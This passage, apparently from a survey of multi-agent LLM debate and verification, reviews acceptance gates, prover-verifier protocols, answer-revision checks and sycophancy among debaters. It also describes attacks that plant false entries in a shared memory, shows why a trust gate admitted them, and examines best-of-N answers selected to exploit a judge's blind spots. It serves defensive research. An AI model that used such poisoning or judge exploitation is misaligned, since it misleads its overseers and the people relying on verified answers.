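Each agent restated the claim, listed the ways it could fail, checked it independently and considered the strongest opposing argument. It then recorded whether the evidence supported the answer, the evidence refuted it, or the reasoning was insufficient but not refuted.

The debate ran for up to five rounds. In each round, the agents saw the current votes, a digest of unresolved disagreements, and the challenges addressed to them. Every agent had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new concrete check. A unanimous vote could end the debate after two full rounds. The system accepted the candidate answer only if at least three agents explicitly judged it to be supported.

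The baseline was a single judge. Both systems used GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, and the table shows averages over three runs.

| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| False acceptances, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| False rejections, of 58 | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Accuracy | 73.1% | 87.7% |
| Problems with every candidate classified correctly, of 58 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

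The single judge did little better than rejecting every answer, which would have been right 70.3% of the time. In terms of the odds formula, the single judge accepted right answers 2.9 times as often as wrong ones, while the debate accepted right answers 29 times as often as wrong ones.

The precision of 92.5% depends on the share of candidate answers that are right. If only one in ten were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 76%. The estimate is also rough because each run accepted only about 40 answers, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. Repeating the debate on the same 58 problems does not remove this uncertainty.

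### What the gate and the roles contributed

A stricter acceptance rule alone would normally reject more correct answers, but false rejections also fell. The debate must therefore have produced better assessments as well. It had far more opportunity to do so, since it used up to 25 model calls per candidate while the single judge used one.

Sun and colleagues separated some of these influences with a 2×2 ablation, which tested the gate and the differing roles in all four combinations. The version with neither still checks each answer repeatedly, so comparing it with the single judge shows the effect of repeated checking. Comparing it with the other three versions shows what the gate and the roles add, separately and together.

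Sun and colleagues found that repeated verification accounted for some of the fall in false acceptances from 24.7 to 3.0, and that the gate and the roles accounted for most of the rest. This result concerns only false acceptances, so it does not explain why the debate rejected fewer right answers.

All five agents are GPT-5.2 with different instructions, although Sun and colleagues call them "heterogeneous". Their roles make them look for different mistakes, which can expose errors that five identical checks would overlook, but the roles do not supply mathematical knowledge that GPT-5.2 lacks.

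### Why right answers still fail

The debate still rejected 21 of the 58 right answers in an average run. Cheng and colleagues found three causes: the hardest solutions were difficult to check, some agents raised mathematically incorrect objections, and some answers had mixed evidence and received fewer than three confirmations.

A lower threshold would keep some correct answers with mixed evidence but would also accept more wrong ones. Incorrect objections need a different remedy, such as checking the objections themselves. In *VeriEvol* (2026), a system that verifies answers for training data, verifiers search for counter-evidence, and another model decides whether each objection is logically valid and grounded in evidence before a fixed gate accepts or rejects the answer. Neither remedy helps much if the model cannot follow a difficult but valid argument, so a dataset filtered this way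 will tend to lose its hardest problems first.

VeRA's ordinary answer check, a separate procedure, shows that a slightly stricter threshold can reject many more correct answers. The judge sees a problem five times, twice with the computed answer and three times with a deliberately altered one, and must say each time whether the answer is right. On 50 problems that people had also judged, requiring four correct verdicts out of five produced one false acceptance and three false rejections. Requiring all five produced no false acceptances but 14 false rejections.

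### Withholding an answer

A system can withhold an unconfirmed answer without treating it as wrong, and pass the question to a stronger model or a person. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) presents Prover-Verifier Deliberation, a protocol built for this purpose.

One model, the prover, chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five claims that can each be checked separately. The verifier never proposes an answer. It can accept the argument, reject it for a clear flaw, or challenge the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover must defend that claim and may change its answer. In the main experiments, the exchange ended in rejection if the verifier had not accepted the argument after twelve turns.

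The system trusts an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. An answer revised under questioning does not qualify even if the verifier then accepts it, because the revision suggests that the prover was unsure. The system withholds the remaining answers, or settles them by a majority vote over the attempts if it must answer every question. Besides precision, measured here on the trusted answers, Sedoc and colleagues report coverage:

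coverage = trusted answers / all questions

Unlike coverage, recall counts only the right answers, so a system could trust 60% of its answers and still have high recall if most of the others were wrong.

Sedoc and colleagues tested the protocol on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. They compared it with other signs that an answer might be reliable, such as agreement among eight separate samples or among three debaters. In another baseline, Reflexion, a model reviews its own answer, which counts as reliable if the model doesn't change it.

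| Answering model | Condition for trusting an answer | Coverage | Precision | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Eight samples agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Three debaters agree | 95% | 85.7% | 33.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Answer unchanged by self-review | 93% | 82.6% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 accepts | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 accepts after at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
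| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini accepts | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite accepts | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |

Answers the verifier accepted were more reliable than the others. With Sonnet and Haiku, these trusted answers were right 84.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the rest. Requiring at least one challenge made the trusted answers more accurate but reduced their number.

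Agreement among eight samples was a better signal for the same model. It covered more questions than the version with a compulsory challenge and was slightly more precise. The verifier used fewer calls, so it may still be the better choice when computing power is limited. A second set of runs gave noticeably different figures for the standard protocol, with 54.5% coverage and 93.5% precision. Agreement among samples again did better, with 81.3% coverage and 96.3% precision, although the samples came from a model with extended thinking.

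However, the two signals caught different mistakes. All eight samples agreed on 142 answers, 12 of which were wrong, and the version with a compulsory challenge left eight of those 12 untrusted. Trusting only answers that passed both tests left 107, of which 103 were right. This raised precision from 91.5% to 96.3% but also removed 27 right answers.

High precision can also be weak evidence that a verifier is good when the prover is already very accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 94.4% of all the questions. Flash-Lite withheld 86 of Pro's answers, about 78 of which were right. Withholding them raised precision by only three percentage points.

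### A verifier outside its knowledge

On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test across many academic fields, the verifier's approval sometimes pointed the wrong way.

| Prover | Verifier | Coverage | Precision | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

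With Sonnet and Haiku, the answers that passed were less accurate than those that did not. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged arguments it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. If so, the gate in practice passed any answer Haiku found no objection to, although the instructions required sound reasoning.

Sedoc and colleagues describe this collapse as a warning that requires no answer key, but comparing the two groups' accuracy requires knowing which answers are right. A user would therefore have to test the verifier on similar questions with known answers before relying on it.

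### Withholding after a debate

Debaters can agree on a wrong answer, and their agreement gives no obvious reason to withhold it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, therefore use the debaters' stated probabilities to decide when the system should answer. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question and give a probability for every option. The system averages the probabilities and keeps each option whose average reaches a threshold. If one option remains, the system answers. If several remain, a person receives the shortlist, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

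Suppose the average is 0.60 for option A and 0.30 for option B. A threshold of 0.35 leaves only A, so the system answers. A threshold of 0.25 leaves both, so it withholds the answer even if all three models prefer A. Wang and colleagues set the threshold using questions with known answers. Their method guarantees that, for similar questions and a fixed number of rounds, the right option stays on the list at least 95% of the time. The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the answers the system gives by itself.

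Debates ended in a unanimous but wrong answer 586 times, and the method flagged 81.9% of these cases by keeping more than one option or none. On questions it resolved before the final round, it was right 90.0–96.8% of the time, depending on the subject. Wang and colleagues attribute this accuracy to selection, because the method passed the harder questions to people. Simple cut-offs on the top probability caught wrong agreement about as well, but they don't provide the guarantee or the shortlist.

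In fact-checking, a gate can require checked evidence instead of confidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes one such gate, called a Tribunal. Two models propose findings with quotations, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the supplied passages. An auditor then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing whether the proposer offered it for or against the claim. A fixed rule derives the verdict from only the findings that pass both checks. If no verdict qualifies, the Tribunal abstains.

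Every system received the same evidence for 300 real claims. A single model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 of them correctly. On its own, the Tribunal judged only 153 to 164 correctly, depending on which models filled its roles, because it abstained on almost half the claims. Abstaining counted as correct only when the right verdict was "not enough information".

The score rose to 195 when the researchers kept the single judge's verdict wherever the Tribunal abstained. The Tribunal's verdicts were right 77–81% of the time across the versions tested, so it still overturned 4–5% of the judge's correct verdicts. Asking the same judge five times and taking a majority vote gave 196 correct verdicts at a similar cost, so the quotations and the auditor did not improve accuracy over simple repetition on this test.

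### When precision is worth the lost answers

Whether a stricter gate is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. If withheld answers are worth nothing, the stricter gate is better when

cost of accepting a wrong answer / value of accepting a right one > right answers lost / wrong answers avoided

In the example with five checkers and 30 right answers in 100, moving from "unless refuted" to "only if confirmed" loses about 9 right answers and avoids about 44 wrong ones. The stricter rule is better even if a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, the same change would lose about 29 right answers and avoid only 3 wrong ones. The stricter rule would then be better only if a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as a right one did good.

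Accepting only positively confirmed answers often makes sense for training data and benchmarks, because a wrong label can spoil later training or testing, while a developer can usually generate another problem to replace a rejected one. The requirement is also easier to justify when unconfirmed questions go to someone who can answer them, because the right answer is then delayed instead of lost. It is harder to justify when right answers are rare and hard to replace.

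Mathematical research is an example of the latter. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider models that produce many candidate proofs, few of them valid, for experts to review. Their system, OSVerify, rejects a proof only on a confirmed error. One model proposes possible errors in the whole proof and in its parts, and a validator decides whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Everything else goes to the experts. The number of proofs they must read for each valid one they receive is

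1 + (invalid proofs passed / valid proofs passed)

Nie and colleagues compared methods that rejected no more than 5% of valid proofs. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, a vote among repeated judgments by gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4% of the invalid proofs, and OSVerify rejected 70.4%. If one proof in twenty were valid, experts would read about 13 of the remaining proofs for each valid one after the vote, and about 7 after OSVerify. These rates are somewhat optimistic for both methods because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they tested on.

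The validator has to separate serious errors from repairable ones, because even good mathematical papers contain mistakes. When Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, it found expert-confirmed mistakes in every paper, but all the main conclusions still held after corrections.

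## Should changes of answer be checked during the debate?

A gate at the end of a debate may come too late to save a correct answer that the debaters have already abandoned. With a revision check, the system decides during the debate whether to allow each change of answer by a debater or the group's majority.

A final check determines whether an answer is good enough to accept. A revision check compares the new answer with the old one, so it can allow a change from a bad answer to a slightly better one. If it rejects the change, the system can keep the old answer.

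The simplest check on changes of answer is to block them all, which makes the final answer the same as the opening vote. This prevents every harmful change but also every correction. In one set of 200 debates among copies of GLM-4.6, Li and colleagues found that the opening majority was right in 152 and wrong in 48. During the debates, 6 of the right majorities became wrong and 5 of the wrong ones became right, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. Blocking every change would have produced only one more correct answer.

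### Replaying saved debates

Li and colleagues tested several blocking rules on saved debates about MMLU-Pro questions among three copies of the same model. Whenever a rule applied, they replaced the debate's final majority answer with its opening majority answer and compared the result with the correct answer.

In a set of 1,255 debates, one rule always kept the opening majority. Another kept it only when the majority changed in the first round of discussion. A third, learned rule used a single threshold on first-round behaviour. A program chose the threshold from some models' debates, then applied it to a model that was not among them.

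| Rule | Harmful flips prevented | Corrections lost | Change in accuracy (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the opening majority | 129 | 97 | +2.55 | −0.16 to +5.06 |
| Keep it if the majority changes in round 1 | 74 | 56 | +1.43 | −0.48 to +3.28 |
| Learned threshold | 59 | 42 | +1.35 | −0.32 to +3.04 |

All three intervals include zero. More seriously, all 129 harmful flips came from four Qwen models, most of whose replies stopped before stating a final answer, apparently because of a 1,024-token limit. The program that read the answers then used a fallback rule to pick an option letter from the unfinished text, so some of the flips may have occurred only because the rule picked a different letter from a truncated reply.

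Li and colleagues reran the four models with extended reasoning switched off. The 1,256 new debates had only 22 harmful flips and 23 corrections. Always keeping the opening majority would now lose one debate overall, as would the rule based on a first-round change, while the learned rule would gain three. Across the six Qwen models, an average of 25% of right majorities had gone wrong, the highest share of any family in the study. The reruns reduce that average to about 4%.

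### Why the balance depends on the model and the task

Always keeping the opening majority did much worse on a separate set of 6,525 debates among four small models. It prevented 251 harmful flips but lost 804 corrections, which lowered accuracy by 8.48 points.

| Model | Debates | Opening majority right | Harmful flips prevented | Corrections lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
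| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 50.7% | 86 | 98 | −0.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 50.6% | 112 | 174 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 45.3% | 50 | 461 | −19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 28.0% | 3 | 71 | −34.0 |

Let p be the share of debates that open with a right majority, h the share of those that go wrong, and c the share of the other debates that end up right. Then

gain from blocking every change = p × h − (1 − p) × c

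For Phi-4-mini, this is 0.506 × 0.102 − 0.494 × 0.163, a loss of about 2.9 points. Blocking is more attractive when the opening vote is usually right, because there are more right answers to protect and fewer wrong ones to correct. It is less attractive when debaters can recognise a sound argument, which raises c.

The numbers of harmful flips and corrections can differ greatly between models, even on the same questions. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, debates among copies of Mistral Small 4 produced 20 harmful flips and 21 corrections. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 10 harmful flips and 47 corrections, although 40 of its debates had no readable opening majority, which may inflate the number of corrections. More reasoning tends to reduce both kinds of change. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium on 2,000 questions, the number of correct majorities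 lost fell from 43 to 33, and the number of corrections fell from 78 to 49.

Blocking every change of answer in the 6,525 debates would have prevented 251 harmful flips but also 804 corrections. It would have been worthwhile only if a harmful flip did more than 3.2 times as much harm as a correction did good.

None of these rules uses evidence, so they can't distinguish a majority that changes because someone found a faulty step from one that changes because a mistake was popular. A check that examined the reasons for a change could in principle tell them apart, but it would have to be accurate. If it blocked 70% of the 251 harmful flips, or about 176, it would still lower accuracy if it also blocked more than 22% of the 804 corrections. Even a check that blocked every harmful flip would lower accuracy if it blocked more than about 31% of the corrections.

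The possible benefit is large, as the 12-point gain in Choi and colleagues' answer-key experiment suggests.

### Which changes do peers cause?

Debaters would change some of their answers even without a debate. In the GPT-4o experiment by Hao and colleagues, they changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% after seeing their peers' answers, and 50.6% after seeing their peers' answers and reasoning.

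Only part of the 46.9% can be attributed to peer influence. Of the 2,436 changes made after seeing peers' answers, 1,342 (55%) came from debaters that also changed their answer when alone, though not always to the same answer. Only 960 (39%) came from debaters that kept their answer when alone but adopted a peer's after seeing it. Checking every change would therefore mean checking many answers that were unstable even without peer influence.

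The table separates changes of answer that debaters made alone from those they made only with peers. The last row covers debaters that kept their answer when alone and after seeing peers' answers, but adopted a peer's answer after reading the reasoning.

| Source of the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
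| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Rethinking alone had the best ratio of corrections to harmful changes, about 1.6 to 1. Peers' reasoning did slightly more harm than good, though a difference of 20 cases could easily be due to chance. A rule that blocked all changes would therefore lose many corrections that don't depend on peers.

How often models change their answers when working alone also depends on the model and the prompt. On questions where copies of the same model disagreed, the rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. In a separate test on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to reconsider and 8.8% when asked to answer again. A single call to the model alone is also a noisy control, because a debater that kept its answer once might have changed it on another attempt.

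Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in 12 combinations of small models and benchmarks, starting solitary revision and debate from the same opening answers. Solitary revision turned fewer right majorities into wrong ones in all 12, but it also made fewer corrections and left more ties. Much of the apparent benefit of peers in these debates came from breaking ties. Solitary revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when a tie counted as wrong, but when a tie received partial credit, it ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate.

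### Predicting a change is easier than predicting harm

A system could save effort by checking only risky changes, if it could identify them. Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features available before the discussion, such as how the opening answers were split. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random case where the event happens than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.80 at predicting whether a debater would adopt a peer's answer, but a version trained to predict harmful adoptions scored only 0.66.

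The 20% of debaters most likely to adopt a peer's answer then received a prompt that encouraged independence. In this group, changes from a right answer to a wrong one fell by 1.4 percentage points, and changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.0, so the prompt had no detectable benefit.

The result was very different when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select debaters that had started with a right answer and kept it when alone. In the riskiest fifth of these, the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. But these debaters had no error to correct, so discouraging them from changing their answers had almost no downside. The researchers conclude that a practical system would need a verifier or some other signal of correctness, which they did not test.

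Li and colleagues had the same difficulty. They measured how easily each debater changed its answer under pressure before the debate, and used this to decide when to keep the opening majority answer. They tuned the rule for net accuracy on some models and then applied it to another. It never blocked a change there, because no threshold that blocked changes had improved accuracy on the tuning models.

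Timing also limits what a check can catch. Of 253 harmful flips in a larger set of debates, 149 began in the first round, 47 in the second and 57 in the third, so a check that ran only after the first round would miss about 41% of them.

### Disagreement without a change of answer

What debaters write about each other's arguments could also trigger a check. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) compared such statements with actual changes of position on 50 opinion questions. The debaters were three GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, in groups of two or three. At each turn, a debater replied to a peer, rated its agreement with the peer's argument, and recorded its own current answer.

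Debaters reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet in groups of two, they switched answers in only 4.1–5.2% of turns. Across all groups, 92.2–96.6% of the answers recorded at a debater's last turn matched its opening answer.

Qian also secretly instructed some debaters to oppose the argument they had just received. The share of recipients that replied with moderate disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the share that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. A check triggered by disagreement would therefore often run when no debater had changed its answer.

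An explicit concession was a much better sign of a change of answer. Debaters that reported strong agreement after a peer pushed back switched their answers in every recorded case in groups of GPT-5.6 models and in 55% of cases in mixed groups, though each figure rests on 20 cases or fewer. Still, a concession is a natural point at which to require the debater to name the evidence that persuaded it.

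A debater can also lose confidence in its reasons while keeping its answer, which a check that compares only answers would miss. Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier position 5.81 on a seven-point scale when it and its peer both continued to disagree, compared with 6.74 after neutral filler text.

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so Qian's results can't show whether blocking a change would help. The low rate of switching also may not carry over to factual questions, where a peer can point out a miscalculation.

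### Checks that arrive late

A verifier may need several rounds to find evidence, and by then the debaters may have changed their answers. Itkin argues in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) that correction based on an outdated answer can make a group's errors swing back and forth instead of dying out.

Suppose an estimate is 10 too high. A verifier that removes half of the current error in each round reduces the error to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. If the verifier instead subtracts half of the error the estimate had five rounds earlier, it keeps subtracting 5 even after the estimate is correct. The error goes from 10 to 5, 0, −5 and −10, and eventually to −22.5. Later corrections then push it up to about +46.

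In its simplest form, the model is

e(t+1) = e(t) − β × e(t−δ)

where e(t) is the error in round t, β is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in rounds. The error dies out only if β is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five. The full model adds debaters that move towards one another's views and a constant pull from faulty peers. Itkin proves the limits for these equations, but whether language models follow them is a separate question.

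The clearest experimental support comes from an experiment on eight questions with numerical answers. A program that knew the correct answer calculated each correction, and the prompt told the debaters to follow it. With a delay of five rounds and β = 0.5, Qwen3.6-35B's estimates overshot the truth in 96% of runs, compared with none when the correction was immediate. Five of the six models showed reliably larger swings with the delay. This shows that models can pass on a delayed correction, but the experiment imposed the correction rule that the theory assumes.

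Itkin also reanalysed debates on factual questions, with an ordinary language model as the verifier. Three debaters received its notes and the answers of four peers that were always wrong. The verifier saw only the first 600 characters of the evidence. The table compares a delay of five rounds with no delay. Each entry gives the change in the standard deviation of the group's average error over the last ten recorded states. Error runs from 0 to 1, and p-values are in brackets.

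| Sampling temperature | Change on PsiloQA | Change on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.004 (p = 0.70) | +0.032 (p = 0.12) |
| 0.7 | +0.002 (p = 0.43) | +0.035 (p = 0.09) |

None of the tests reached the usual 0.05 significance threshold, but with 15 questions in each, they could have missed a real effect. The error varied in some debates even without any delay, so delay can't be the only cause.

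A newer experiment with 400 questions was inconclusive. Debaters often declined to answer, and the delay could have made the errors more or less variable depending on how those missing answers are filled in. The share of correct answers was 61.2% with the delay and 59.8% without it on PsiloQA, and 79.1% and 78.1% on TruthfulQA. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The data therefore support the theory only when a program supplies the correction and the answer is a number that can overshoot the correct value. They do not show that late checks destabilise ordinary factual debates.

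## Do these rules resist misleading arguments?

A right answer can lose to a misleading argument because a debater concedes too easily, because the evidence contains false claims, or because someone selected the argument for its power to persuade the judge. These problems need different remedies. A debater that doesn't concede easily can still accept a false claim planted in the evidence, and checking facts does not help much if the judge prefers the longer speech.

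### Debaters that agree too easily

Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree too readily with whoever they are talking to. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) controlled this tendency with eight versions of a debater's standing instructions. These range from level 1, the "troublemaker", which reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to level 8, the "peacemaker", which puts agreement ahead of accuracy. They tested every combination of levels for pairs of debaters drawn from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, on questions from MMLU-Pro and a set of common-sense questions.

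Accuracy was usually lowest when both debaters were very agreeable. The best pairs were less agreeable overall, though they often combined a stubborn debater with a more accommodating one. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points, on MMLU-Pro with one Qwen and one Llama model. Part of this gap is luck, because the best of dozens of combinations will tend to look better than it is.

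On the common-sense questions, two copies of Qwen scored between 81.98% and 83.87%, and the mixed pair scored between 78.95% and 82.06%. A single Qwen model without debate scored 85.50%, higher than either pair in any setting.

Adding a judge mattered more than adjusting the debaters. For the results in the table, the judge is Qwen3-32B, which reads the debate and chooses one debater's answer, and no model has a set level of agreeableness.

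| Debaters | Test | Best single model | Debate, no judge | Debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | MMLU-Pro | 66.46% | 66.60% | 71.10% |
| Qwen and Llama | MMLU-Pro | 66.46% | 65.80% | 72.30% |
| Two Qwen and a Llama | MMLU-Pro | 66.46% | 73.00% | 74.20% |
| Two Qwen | Common sense | 85.50% | 83.62% | 86.65% |
| Qwen and Llama | Common sense | 85.50% | 81.00% | 86.49% |
| Two Qwen and a Llama | Common sense | 85.50% | 85.91% | 86.65% |

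The judge helped most with two debaters, who have no majority when they disagree. With three debaters, it added only about one point. Varying the judge's agreeableness across the same eight levels hardly changed accuracy, possibly because a judge facing two different answers cannot agree with both.

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate each debater's sycophancy, or how far it echoed its peers. Across the common-sense debates, these ratings correlated at 0.902 with how often debaters switched from right answers to wrong ones. This figure overstates how well sycophancy explains these switches, because the rating instructions define sycophancy partly as changing a response to match others without independent reasoning. A debater that adopts a peer's wrong answer will therefore tend to score high on both measures.

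Weak peers add to the problem. In Laddha and colleagues' tests of small judges, the best panel of three different models reached 84.52% accuracy, while its strongest member reached 87.81% alone. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that debaters may follow whoever writes most forcefully, or organise the whole discussion around an early argument that others keep repeating. The paper proposes these as explanations for a drop in reliability but does not test them separately.

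Making debaters more stubborn does not help them recognise a good argument. Requiring evidence could, since debaters would need to give way only to arguments backed by evidence that can be checked. But debaters could then use evidence to mislead each other.

### False facts in shared memory

An exact quotation can mislead even when its source is honest, and the danger is greater when someone can add false statements to the source. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) studies this danger in a memory that several debaters share. The memory stores facts from long conversations as short entries, which can conflict, as "Maria works at the library" does with "Maria works at the hospital".

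Most memory systems resolve such a conflict before any debater sees it, for example by keeping the newest entry. The researchers compared this approach with one that shows the debaters all the conflicting entries, along with who wrote each one, its trust level, how many pieces of evidence support it, and whether a later entry has replaced it. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b then debated for two rounds, and a judge gave the final answer.

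To test resistance to false facts, the researchers planted memory entries that contradicted true ones and appeared newer. They did this for the 122 of 603 questions whose answer the memory could hold as a single entry. Answers were short phrases, so F1 here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

Showing the conflicts raised F1 from 0.116 to 0.456 and reduced the number of questions on which the attack succeeded from 22 to 7. Both versions used about the same number of tokens. On 17 questions, only one version resisted the attack, and on 16 of those it was the version that showed the conflicts.

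F1 rose by far more than the fall in successful attacks can explain. When the system resolved conflicts by itself, most wrong answers were not the planted ones, so the debaters often failed without accepting the false claim. Showing a conflict also restores the true entry to the prompt and draws attention to it, and in this test that entry contained the answer. The gain would probably be smaller for questions whose answers do not appear in any conflict.

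#### A retrieval limit that hid the effect

The benefit was much smaller in the first experiments. The system could consider only 40 entries per question, and it chose them by their distance from the names in the question and by trust, not by relevance. When a person appeared in hundreds of entries, the system often left out the one with the answer. The planted contradiction was among the retrieved entries for only 12 of 51 attacked questions. This rose to 27 with a limit of 100 entries and to 40 with a limit of 200.

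With the original limit, showing conflicts raised F1 by only 0.084 on attacked questions, and successful attacks fell from 5 to 3 of 51, which could easily be chance. When the system resolved conflicts itself, the higher limit raised the attack success rate from 9.8% to 18.0%, because the false entries now reached the debaters. An attack success rate can therefore be low because the false entries didn't reach the debaters, even if the defence doesn't work.

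The table shows how much each mechanism changed F1 under both limits. The first column covers 100 questions, about half of them attacked, and the second covers attacked questions only. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Mechanism | Limit of 40 | Limit of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Showing conflicts, with search by linked entries | +0.043* | +0.340* |
| Showing conflicts, with a choice of search methods | +0.077* | +0.143* |
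| Trust check on new entries | −0.019 | −0.075* |
| Using the entries' origins to choose a search method | −0.002 | −0.096* |
| Ranking search results by trust | −0.059 | −0.065 |

#### Why the trust check did harm

The trust check is an acceptance gate for memory. It gives each new entry a score:

trust = writer's credibility × fit with existing entries × (1 − penalty for contradiction)

An entry fits well if the memory already contains the names in it and connects them closely. The gate accepts an entry if its score is at least the median score of previously accepted entries.

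The planted entries passed easily because they used names the memory already contained, whereas only 53% of correct answers did. A false statement made from familiar names therefore scored higher than a true one that mentioned something for the first time. The gate originally rejected none of the 122 planted entries, and it rejected three after the researchers made several repairs. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, since it would reject true statements that mention something new before it rejected false ones made from familiar names.

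When the gate accepted a replacement, it also marked the existing entry as out of date. It marked 123 entries this way in the test, including some that were true. F1 fell by 0.075. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 9, a difference too small to matter. Khan, Khalid and colleagues conclude that a gate needs to compare a new entry with the one it would replace, or look for independent support, instead of relying on how familiar the new entry looks.

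Showing conflicts also helped on 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, but the gain there was clear only for the 33 where the search returned a conflict. All the experiments used one model. Giving the debaters the entire conversation was still more accurate than any form of retrieval, though it took about 13 times as many tokens per question.

### Answers chosen to please the judge

A judge can see misleading arguments even when no one inserts them deliberately. If a developer repeatedly keeps the answers that a judge likes best, some will be right and others will contain mistakes that this judge tends to miss. The more strongly the developer selects, the more of these mistaken answers there can be.

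In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this effect with best-of-N selection, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score from the judge. Suppose there is a pool of N answers, ranked so that the highest-scoring one has rank N. If the system draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that it keeps the answer with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

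With 10 random draws from a pool of 50 answers, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. Best-of-N is a substitute for training that takes less compute. Training also makes high-scoring answers more likely, but it changes the model itself.

A critic changes the scores used for selection. Suppose the judge gives a wrong but convincing program 0.9 and a correct one 0.7. A critic then finds an input on which the wrong program fails, and that program's score drops to 0.2. A weak objection to the correct program lowers its score only to 0.6, so it now scores higher than the wrong one.

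The main experiments used 28 questions of three types: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, critiques and rebuttals. Qwen3.6-35B was the judge, and its probability of replying "yes" was the score.

When the researchers selected programs by the judge's score alone, stronger selection raised the score but lowered the share of correct programs. Adding a critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the grid puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and the extra speeches raised it further. For Lean proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

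Longer debates also use more tokens, so the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers an equal amount of extra thinking. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean proofs.

Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference to average accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly when the system averaged the judge's scores over them, which reduces noise. The experiment used so few questions that it could have missed a modest benefit from stronger critics.

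#### A counterexample with the wrong number

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how a critique can convince a judge for partly wrong reasons. A program must calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with N arms, each M steps long. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) from one sample.

In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula worked for all of them. The judge's score was 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic tried two arms of length one, for which the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4. The judge's score fell to zero.

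The correct answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first end, one to return to the centre, and three more on average to reach the other end. The critic found an input on which the program fails, but miscalculated what the program should print. This critique would satisfy a rule that required only a failing input, and the verdict would be right. But a critic that can miscalculate the expected output can also wrongly reject a correct program, so the system should compute the expected output independently where it can.

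### Why rebuttals help in some experiments

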